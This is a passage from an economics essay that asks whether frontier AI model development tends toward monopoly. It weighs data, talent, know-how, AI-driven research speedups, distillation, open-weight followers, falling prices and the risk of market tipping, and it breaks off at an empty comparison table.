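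The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year, about a quarter of what the company spent on research and training in 2025. Since an environment is non-rival, a specialist firm can build one and sell it to several developers. A newcomer faces much the same prices as the incumbents, so there is no barrier in Stigler's sense. But if each developer builds its own, a second supplier must duplicate another fixed cost. Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore weakens the case for monopoly based on user data and slightly strengthens the case based on training costs.

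Synthetic data has a similar effect, since developers use compute to generate it. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 estimate that about 70% of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic. An early success was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the results of these games could be used to separate good play from bad. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks. In legal advice and prose style, which lack them, a model trained on its own output may repeat its mistakes, so developers still need people's writing and judgement.

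### Coding tools, agents and assistants that remember

Usage data has regained some value in software development. In September 2025, the coding-software company Cursor explained how it trains Tab, its code-completion tool, on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. The retrained version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This is the loop that Narechania described, with customers' responses serving as the reward in training.

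It is less clear that the loop protects Cursor. The company needed up to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. At 400 million requests a day, it handles about 33 million in that time. A competitor with a tenth of the traffic could collect as many in 20 hours, so it could still learn from its users, though more slowly.

Users also accept or reject a suggested line of code immediately, but an agent may spend hours changing a program, and its user may approve the result and find a fault a month later. OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers that they will not train on their data by default, so much of the most valuable work is never used for training. Application companies can learn from their own users, although Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a model's owner can set the terms on which it receives data from other companies' applications.

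Goldstein and Salib concede that data from people at work may matter more as developers train models for practical jobs. They imagine a model that learns electrical repair by watching a video feed and telling a person what to do. They doubt that this would count as user data, since the developer might have to pay the electrician rather than charge them. If so, a newcomer could hire electricians too. An incumbent whose customers already use its model for repairs would still have an advantage, because it would be paid while collecting the same recordings.

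Assistants now also store information about each user, such as the projects someone is working on and how they like their letters written. This makes an assistant more useful to people the longer they use it, which helps a company keep its customers. *The Memory Wars* (2025) predicts that this will produce a winner-take-all market, but the stored information doesn't help a company win new customers, because what an assistant remembers about one person does not improve its answers to another. A company with a billion users knows no more about a new customer than a company with a million does. Schrepel and Pentland reasoned the same way about personal models in 2023 and expected strong competition to supply them.

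An assistant's memory makes existing customers harder for rivals to win over, because anyone who switches has to start again. This switching cost grows as more people settle on an assistant. But one person's stored memories amount to a small text file, and the user could give a copy to another company. If customers have the right to export that file in a form other assistants can read, most of this obstacle disappears, at little cost to the company that holds it.

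## Talent and know-how

A researcher who has helped train a frontier model can resign and start work for a competitor within weeks. A developer does not own its researchers as a water company owns its pipes, and they fail all five tests for a physical barrier. A newcomer needs its own researchers but does not have to connect them to each customer. Researchers can move to another city, and a firm that closes stops paying their salaries. Their knowledge of current methods goes out of date within a few years. Each researcher works for one employer at a time, so a busy team has no spare capacity for a price war.

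Talent can still be a scarce-input barrier, because a newcomer may be unable to hire enough people with the right experience.

### Why experienced researchers are scarce

People learn to build frontier models mainly by working on them, which takes years, and only a few companies run such projects. Korinek and Vipra therefore expect the supply of experienced people to respond very little to pay in the short run, so if all developers raised salaries, they would mostly be paying the same people more.

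Researchers also prefer employers with plenty of compute, and they do better work alongside experienced colleagues. Both favour the companies that already lead, so a newcomer often has to hire people away from them at a premium. Universities may be slow to train more researchers. Korinek and Vipra cite a count in which the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next group.

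The premium can be large because skilled people save compute. A small team that finds a way to cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by 10% saves $100 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The *New York Times* reported that summer that Meta had agreed to pay a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. These offers were exceptional, but even at $10 million each, 100 researchers would cost a newcomer $1 billion a year, about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute for research and training in 2025.

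Whether the premium is a barrier in George Stigler's sense depends on how the incumbents respond. Suppose a leading developer pays a researcher $3 million a year and a newcomer has to offer $5 million. Only the newcomer bears the extra $2 million, so Stigler would count it as a barrier. If the leader matches the offer, the difference disappears, but both now pay more. Research salaries are a fixed cost, and higher fixed costs leave room for fewer firms, so a bidding war can concentrate the market even when all the bidders pay the same. A young company has one advantage in such a war, because it can pay partly in shares that might multiply in value.

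### Deals that move a team

A large company can also hire most of a start-up's key staff at once and pay the start-up for a licence to its technology. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy". Their examples from 2024 are Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. The table adds two deals from 2025. The payment figures, except Inflection's, come from press reports.

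| Start-up | Larger company | Year | Payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft | 2024 | $650 million licence | Co-founders and most staff |
| Character.AI | Google | 2024 | Licence worth about $2.7 billion | Founders and some researchers |
| Scale AI, which prepares training data | Meta | 2025 | $14.3 billion for a 49% stake | Chief executive and some colleagues |
| Windsurf, which makes a coding tool | Google | 2025 | $2.4 billion licence | Chief executive and some researchers |

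The larger company gets people who already work well together, and the start-up formally continues to exist. Antitrust authorities took an interest in the Inflection deal because it might have been a disguised takeover.

These deals remove a possible competitor and send its staff to a company that already has money and chips. But they also return money to the start-up's investors, so less of their original investment is sunk. An investor who expects this kind of rescue if a start-up fails will be more willing to fund a new entrant.

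### How know-how escapes

Any number of developers can use the same idea once it is known. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj ask about appropriability, which is a firm's ability to control the knowledge behind its innovations. If the leaders cannot keep what they learn to themselves, a newcomer can use their discoveries without paying for the research.

Patents do little to protect the leaders. US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, which may include much machine-learning research, and the field moves faster than patent offices.

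Secrecy and experience protect the leaders better. Textbooks cover the statistics and computer science, but Azoulay and colleagues compare much of the remaining work to a craft. Experienced engineers develop an intuition for which design to choose, how to clean the data and which settings to change when a run goes wrong. Azoulay and colleagues see a parallel in the early years of genetic engineering, when the basic science was public but the technique spread slowly, as people learned it by working beside the pioneers for long periods.

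Employees who leave a developer take its craft knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in March 2024 its best model briefly led the public ranking that Korinek and Vipra used. Ordinary turnover is also enough to spread a method. If 20 people know a technique and each has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all of them stay is only about 12%. If three people know it, the chance is 73%, so a developer has a reason to tell as few of its staff as possible.

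The law determines how soon a departing employee can help a competitor. A non-compete agreement bars someone from working for a rival for a set time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such agreements since the nineteenth century. tmychow concludes that secrets there "do not stay secret for very long" and contrasts AI developers with firms that trade shares on their own account, which hire from much the same pool of people. The trading firms' non-competes can last three years, and the firms enforce confidentiality in court. In one British case, a trading firm's private prosecution sent a former researcher to prison. tmychow thinks this protection helps several trading firms keep their specialities for a long time.

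Trade-secret law still forbids Californian employees to copy files when they leave. California's ban on non-compete agreements does not cover laboratories elsewhere. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain on paid leave for up to a year. Such a delay matters a great deal because frontier models go out of date within months.

Published models spread know-how too, though only part of it. In 2022 Meta released a language model called OPT along with its training logbooks, which recorded the many small decisions that engineers usually keep to themselves. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests from researchers for its next model, Llama, someone leaked the parameters online. Within a month, universities and start-ups had built a series of improved versions. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that by the end of 2023, 30%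 of the language models from start-ups and academic groups descended from Llama. But people can adapt a trained model without learning how to train its successor. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Meta kept control of the computing resources and so of how it would train later versions.

They conclude that the leading firms can keep much of their know-how secret for now, but that secrecy is unlikely to keep newcomers out for long, especially as skilled people become less scarce and move between firms. They still expect a concentrated market, because incumbents control other things a newcomer needs, such as compute and private data.

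However, the leaders have become more secretive since the release of ChatGPT. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recently examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

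### AI as a substitute for researchers

The scarcity of researchers matters less if models can do their work. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's amended stock-market filing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

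Writing code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy,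 and that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

Writing 45 times as much code speeds up research by less than 45 times. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of it spent writing code and half spent choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If only the coding becomes 45 times faster, the project still takes just over five weeks. Thomas Kwa of METR makes the same argument about an earlier Anthropic figure, though some of his colleagues disagree. He argues that work other than coding limits the total gain if it is a strict bottleneck. Anthropic's own estimate fits this pattern. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

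The bottleneck may be easing, because Claude has also become better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic tested it at difficult points in real research sessions, and its choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Researchers disagree about how much more productive AI would have to make staff to double the pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster. Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain it had observed, or about fortyfold. If Redwood is right, progress is close to doubling. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026)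 reports that by November Anthropic said it was near its threshold for drastically faster progress.

### Who gains from AI researchers?

AI labour could lower the barrier to entry for everyone. Because developers sell access to their models, a newcomer that cannot hire a hundred experienced engineers could hire ten and rent agents to do the rest of the work. It would no longer have to outbid Meta for people, and the model it rents may include some of the know-how it lacks.

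But replacing researchers with AI agents would make compute the scarce input instead of talent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible end point at which a model, given enough compute, designs and develops its own successor. The Decoder reports that in this scenario only compute would limit the pace of progress. If an agent cost $5 an hour to run, 30,000 of them working around the clock would cost $1.3 billion a year. A newcomer could afford 300, at $13 million a year, which would help it build a good model but not keep up with the leader. It would also depend on a competitor to supply the agents.

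Korinek and Vipra draw the opposite inference, describing an intelligence feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model improves its next model fastest. Unlike a data feedback loop, this one does not depend on customers, and the leader can keep its best model to itself indefinitely. Since the research is a fixed cost, a leader that gets more from each dollar of it also has an advantage that grows with each generation, a form of increasing returns. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the loop by requiring developers to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their most capable tools.

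The loop separates developers only if their internal models differ enough. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, measured by the progress a developer would make without AI. The leader uses an unreleased model, and the follower uses the best model on sale, which makes its research 1.8 times as fast as without AI. The follower may also progress 25% faster because it can copy what others have discovered.

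| Leader's research speed | Follower's speed from AI | Gain from copying | Lead after one year, in months of progress without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | None | 8.4 |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 25% | 3.0 |
| 3 times | 1.8 times | None | 20.4 |
| 3 times | 1.8 times | 25% | 15.0 |

A follower can catch up by copying if the leader's research is only slightly faster, but if it is much faster, the follower falls further behind despite copying. Anthropic's August estimate that AI had less than doubled research speed suggests that developers with good models still differed little in speed, because the whole benefit of AI was small. The difference could become much larger if a new model speeds up the leader's research several-fold before the leader releases it.

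Faster progress across the industry would not show which inference is right. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The acceleration began around April 2024, when AI still wrote a minority of the code at leading laboratories. That October, Google said AI wrote just over a quarter of its new code. Epoch AI notes that the timing matches the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which is a more likely cause than AI-written code. Because the index tracks the best score from any developer, it would rise faster whether one company was pulling ahead or all of them were speeding up.

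A better measure is the gap in months between particular developers over several generations of models. If each model helps the leader train the next, that feedback loop should widen the gap with every generation. If cheap AI labour is helping everyone, newcomers with small teams should take less time than earlier newcomers did to match a level of capability the leader has reached.

A developer could test the feedback loop directly by giving one group of researchers its newest unreleased model and a similar group the best model on public sale, setting both the same problems, and comparing their progress. A large difference would support the feedback loop, provided the developer also keeps its models private for a long time. If it releases each one within a few weeks, its rivals soon have the same help. Developers have the data to show how much the newer models help and how long they stay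 private, but Anthropic removed this kind of information from METR's report.

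## Have new firms been able to enter and catch up?

Two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook Google in AI. Google had looked set to lead the field in 2017, when its researchers had just invented the transformer and few companies had as much money or computing power. Goldstein and Salib take this as evidence that incumbents' advantages do not keep newcomers out.

A market can be a natural monopoly even if new firms have entered it successfully, but their entry helps show whether the barriers are high enough to leave one firm alone. For AI models, the barriers depend on where a newcomer enters. A firm entering at the frontier has to match the best models on sale, while a firm entering behind it offers roughly what the leaders offered some months earlier, usually at a much lower price.

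### Newcomers that reached the frontier

OpenAI, founded in 2015, set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for compute. Korinek and Vipra report that Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in it by late 2024. Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib argue that capital always comes from earlier successes and that none of these investors controls its start-up outright. Even so, both companies had money and cloud computing from large incumbents, which most start-ups lack.

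Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three on the LMSYS leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra think this shows how contestable the frontier is for anyone willing to spend enough. The market is not contestable in Baumol's sense, because xAI could not have recovered the cost of its training runs if they had failed. But xAI's rise shows that no patent, secret method or private dataset was enough to keep out a rich newcomer.

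The cost of entry has since risen. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. xAI spent heavily and still lost ground. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4, released in July 2025, used more than seven times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later. Grok 4 scored slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. In mid-2026, xAI charged $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5, while Anthropic charged $50 for its best model.

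The newest developer near the top is China's Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that the model ranked third on a widely used index of model quality, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten weeks before the release, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive had said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. After the release, Moonshot temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them, and the US leaders quickly released new models.

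### Start-ups that left the race

Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI all raised large sums to build their own models, and in 2024 each lost its founders to a technology giant through a hiring deal. Character.AI continued as a companion service until it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, though the company had once been worth more than $1 billion. Character.AI also faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its service, so its failure is weak evidence about the cost of competing in models.

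The number of firms still at the frontier is more informative. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic as the top four developers. By May 2026 Gertz and Kilcrease counted three US laboratories at the frontier. Meanwhile the market grew enormously. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for all generative AI in 2023, and Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the cost of competing had stayed constant, this growth would have made room for several more firms.

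Established technology companies that fall behind can still catch up by spending heavily. Meta had fallen well behind with its Llama models, but in April 2026 it released a new model, Muse Spark, that scored within three points of the leader on Epoch AI's index.

### Entry behind the frontier

Many more companies have entered with models behind the frontier, often giving them away. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta did so because its first Llama model, released in February 2023, was clearly worse than the best models, and publishing it was the only way for a latecomer to have an impact. Competition had in effect pushed the price of Meta's model to zero.

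Chinese developers later took the same route. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace their rush into language models to late 2022, when US chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT came a month apart. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, notes that Meta used to make the leading open-weight models, but over the past year they have all come from China. Mistral, founded in 2023, is also still competing, and in October 2026 it published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model.

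Amazon joined the competition on 1 December 2026 with an open-weight model called Ergo. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. Although Amazon has its own chips, a very large cloud business and a stake in Anthropic, it chose to compete on price.

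A cheap model of this kind can take business from the best one without replacing it. If Opus costs $10 a task and Ergo $1, a customer with 100 tasks would pay $1,000 to send them all to Opus. Sending them all to Ergo first and passing its 35 failures to Opus would cost $450. The customer needs a way to detect failures, which programmers often have because they can run tests.

Newcomers behind the frontier compete mainly with one another. Taboga finds that within days of the release of Kimi K3, two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35% and 17% of their value, while Alphabet lost 6.5% and a thinly traded future linked to Anthropic lost 1.8%. Taboga does not attribute these falls to the release alone, because other news moved markets that week. Still, investors seem to have expected a new supplier to hurt firms that sell little besides a model.

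### How a follower catches up

Goldstein and Salib expect fast followers to keep pace "indefinitely" because, under the scaling laws, performance rises as a small power of the compute used in training. If performance is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1, for example, doubling it takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much compute. A leader would then struggle to get further ahead, while a firm with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79% of its performance.

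Better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can therefore match the leader's current model in about 27 months, even without learning anything directly from the leader.

Followers have in fact been much quicker, as Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show. Those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are especially uncertain.

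| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5's score in under six months, with about an eleventh of the compute. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.

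Followers catch up partly by copying methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which several laboratories imitated within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their models.

Followers can also learn from the leaders' models through distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. That model learns from worked solutions rather than by trial and error. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. That many tokens would cost less than $9,000 at R1's launch price for output. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 per million tokens.

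Distillation works less well for smaller models. On a mathematics competition test where R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model nearly as large scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use, and that developers probably still need their own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task. It tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold.

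A saving of that size would greatly shorten the wait. If copying and distillation cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of s, a tenth of the leader's compute is enough after 8 × log₂(10/s) months.

| Saving from copying and distillation | Months until a tenth of the leader's compute is enough |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Threefold | 14 |
| Fivefold | 8 |
| Sevenfold | 4 |

The formula leaves out training time, and it gives the wait to match one particular model, which the leader will have replaced by then. A company that follows at lower cost therefore stays a steady distance behind. Epoch AI doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute can close the gap completely.

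### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The best-known evidence for cheap entry is the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts at $5.576 million, while OpenAI has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek calculated its figure by assuming a rent of $2 an hour for the 2.788 million chip-hours it used on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

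According to the technical report, the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to choose its architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also assumes rented chips. Buying DeepSeek's cluster would cost about $82 million, at the $40,000 assumed earlier for a chip and its share of a server.

DeepSeek's reported figure is credible as a measure of the final training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that such a model needs about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap to train partly because it activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

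Analysts disagree about what DeepSeek's reported training cost means for newcomers. SemiAnalysis objected that it leaves out the research needed to make a run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that the comparison is fair because OpenAI's figure leaves out research as well. That is true of the two final runs, but they were 21 months apart. If training costs halve every eight months, a $100 million model should cost about $16 million after 21 months, so DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of about three, and the rest of the difference comes from training later.

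A newcomer would gain little by repeating the V3 run, even if anyone can now do it for $5 million, because V3 is free to download. To earn money, the newcomer needs a model that is better or cheaper than the free ones, and it has to pay for its own experiments to develop one. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

Investors at first read the low cost as bad news for chipmakers, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in late January 2025. Taboga reports that over the next 18 months, use of both closed and open models kept growing, and demand for AI chips did not decline. People seem to have used models more because they became cheaper.

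### How far behind the open models are

Researchers measure how far followers trail leaders by estimating how long ago the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, reached the level of today's best open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

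| Published | What researchers compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's general index | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber capabilities, UK institute | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The longer lags in the later rows come from specialised tests, so they do not show that the gap is widening. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably closer to what customers experience. On these tests the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

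Even a four-month lead is long, because frontier models lose their share of sales so quickly that an open equivalent usually arrives after their best months. Epoch AI also finds that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier capabilities within about a year. A developer therefore cannot rely on one level of capability for long and has to keep improving its models or sell something else with them.

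A constant lag can still become more damaging to the leaders, because some customers stop caring how much better the latest model is once a follower's model is good enough for the job. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. It says that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

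### How quickly prices have fallen

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 answered 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, of five- to tenfold a year.

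Prices drop fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, they drop 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology remove it.

Established firms account for some of the fall in prices. The steepest example, from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna, is between two OpenAI models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models also become cheaper at any given level of performance.

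How much a monopolist would have cut its price as its costs fell depends on how its customers respond to price. The salt works' customers bought 1,000 tonnes less for every extra dollar, and a monopolist facing such demand passes on only half of any fall in its running cost. Its price could never drop 725-fold, as the price of the science questions did. If instead a 1% price cut raised sales by the same percentage at every price, the monopolist's price would fall in proportion to its running cost. Falling prices are therefore some evidence of competition, but weaker than they seem.

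### Why many customers still pay for the leaders

Goldstein and Salib argue that if open models match the best models of a few months earlier at a fraction of the price, the leaders should be able to charge extra only for what open models cannot yet do. Actual prices are further apart than this would suggest. Taboga lists the following costs of running one large set of tests in July 2026, a measure that accounts for some models using more tokens to reach an answer.

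| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | Cost of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | 73 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $15.00 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |

GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed model by only about five points on the index. Fable 5 cost nearly eight times as much to run as GLM-5.2 and was slower. Either some customers value small differences in quality highly, or customers are paying for more than quality. Kimi K3 was also cheaper than the leaders, but by much less than DeepSeek's R1 had been. R1's output cost $2.19 per million tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

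*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that even drastic price differences do not fully shift demand. Closed models keep the valuable tasks, while open models handle large volumes of cheaper work. However, use has been shifting quickly. Taboga reports that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, whereas by July 2026 the four leading US laboratories handled only 23%. According to Axios, businesses say flagship models are too expensive for routine work, which other models can do for up to 50 times less.

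The leaders can process a small share of tokens and still collect a large share of revenue. If they process 23% of the tokens and charge ten times as much per token as other firms, they collect 75% of the money. Their sales suggest they are doing well outside OpenRouter too. Goldstein and Salib cite a report that OpenAI's revenue passed an annual rate of $25 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic reached $68 billion in the third quarter.

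Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's margins look like a secure monopolist's. Anthropic made an operating profit of roughly 8% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of about 3% in the third. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI industry in 2045 with four leading companies, each making a profit of about 1% on $10 trillion of revenue, a margin much like a grocery shop's. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any large public technology company. These figures don't show market power, because most of the revenue is spent on compute, which revenue per employee doesn't account for.

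Taboga attributes the leaders' resilience to what they sell with the model, such as reliable capacity, contracts that customers trust, links to other software and records of past use. He compares open models to the free software of the 1990s, which did not eliminate profits but shifted them to support, integration and distribution. In the week that Zhipu lost a third of its value, Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop good open models, fell by about 1%. Both have large businesses through which they can sell AI.

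An existing product is also the quickest way to reach a mass audience. Google can put Gemini on phones, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A newcomer with an equally good model has no comparable way to reach users. xAI is the exception among recent start-ups because its founder owned the social network X.

Most evidence on switching between models comes from buyers who find it easy. *Demand for LLMs* finds that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, and that some new models mainly attract new use while others take it from competitors. Such data leave out large companies, which Zhang and colleagues expect to switch more slowly because each has tested its software with a particular model. The data also leave out model developers' own apps, where the developer changes the default model at each release and most users never compare it with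 a rival's. Easy switching therefore helps newcomers most among the buyers these data cover.

### Can the leaders stop others from copying them?

Leading AI firms now treat distillation as a threat. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Google has complained that someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to copy its reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East.

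It is difficult to completely stop rivals from training on a model's answers, because a company that sells answers has to show them to its customers. A developer can forbid the practice in its terms of service, close suspicious accounts and hide its model's reasoning. R1 was unusual in 2025 for showing its reasoning, which made it easy to learn from. A developer can also keep its strongest model for itself or for selected customers, as Epoch AI notes. That would slow followers much more, but the developer would lose sales. Anthropic has compute commitments of $900 billion to pay for, so it can hardly afford to keep its best models off the market for long.

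If such measures worked well enough to remove a fivefold saving, the wait in the earlier calculation would grow from 8 months to 27. The lag therefore depends partly on the leaders' policies, and could change even if it has been stable in the past.

### Could the market still tip to one firm?

A market tips when one firm's lead starts to sustain itself and customers move to it until few remain elsewhere. A market can still tip when prices are low and firms are losing heavily, because firms that expect it to tip have a good reason to accept losses while they compete to win it. Suppose the eventual winner will earn $40 billion and two equal firms each have an even chance of winning. Each would accept losses of up to $20 billion to keep competing, so prices would be lowest just before one firm gained a monopoly. The American railways' price wars ended similarly.

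Korinek and Vipra add that it is hard to tell whether a young industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand is selling below cost. The prices independent companies charge to run open-weight models are a better guide to costs. Anyone may host DeepSeek's model, so a firm that does cannot win a monopoly on it and has little reason to sell at a loss. Taboga observes that the cost of renting chips limits the price of such a model. Its low price must reflect cheap technology, at least for inference.

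The host does not pay to train the model, though, so another company must. Epoch AI describes how quickly developers change their minds about giving models away. Meta's chief executive called open source "the path forward" in 2024, but less than two years later the company released Muse Spark as a closed model, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed models, while Baidu moved from closed to open after DeepSeek's success. If most of these developers stopped publishing their models, the free alternatives would be out of date within a year and the leaders would have more freedom to set prices.

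*The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, stresses that no durable market power has emerged after several years of warnings. OpenAI's market share nearly halved between early 2023 and early 2026, and its main rival started six years after it did, which counts against the market tipping quickly to one firm. But for most of that time, the feedback loop in which a leading firm uses its best model to speed up its own research was barely under way, so this record doesn't rule out tipping later.

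### Which kind of market the record fits

The three possibilities would affect the number of firms differently. If one firm's cost advantage were decisive, rivals would fail or merge until only that firm remained. In a natural oligopoly, a few firms would stay, and the number would hardly rise as the market grew. With open entry, growth and high profits would keep attracting new competitors. The table compares each observation with these outcomes, since none of the observations changes the cost comparison itself.

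| Observation | One firm survives | Natural oligopoly | Open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
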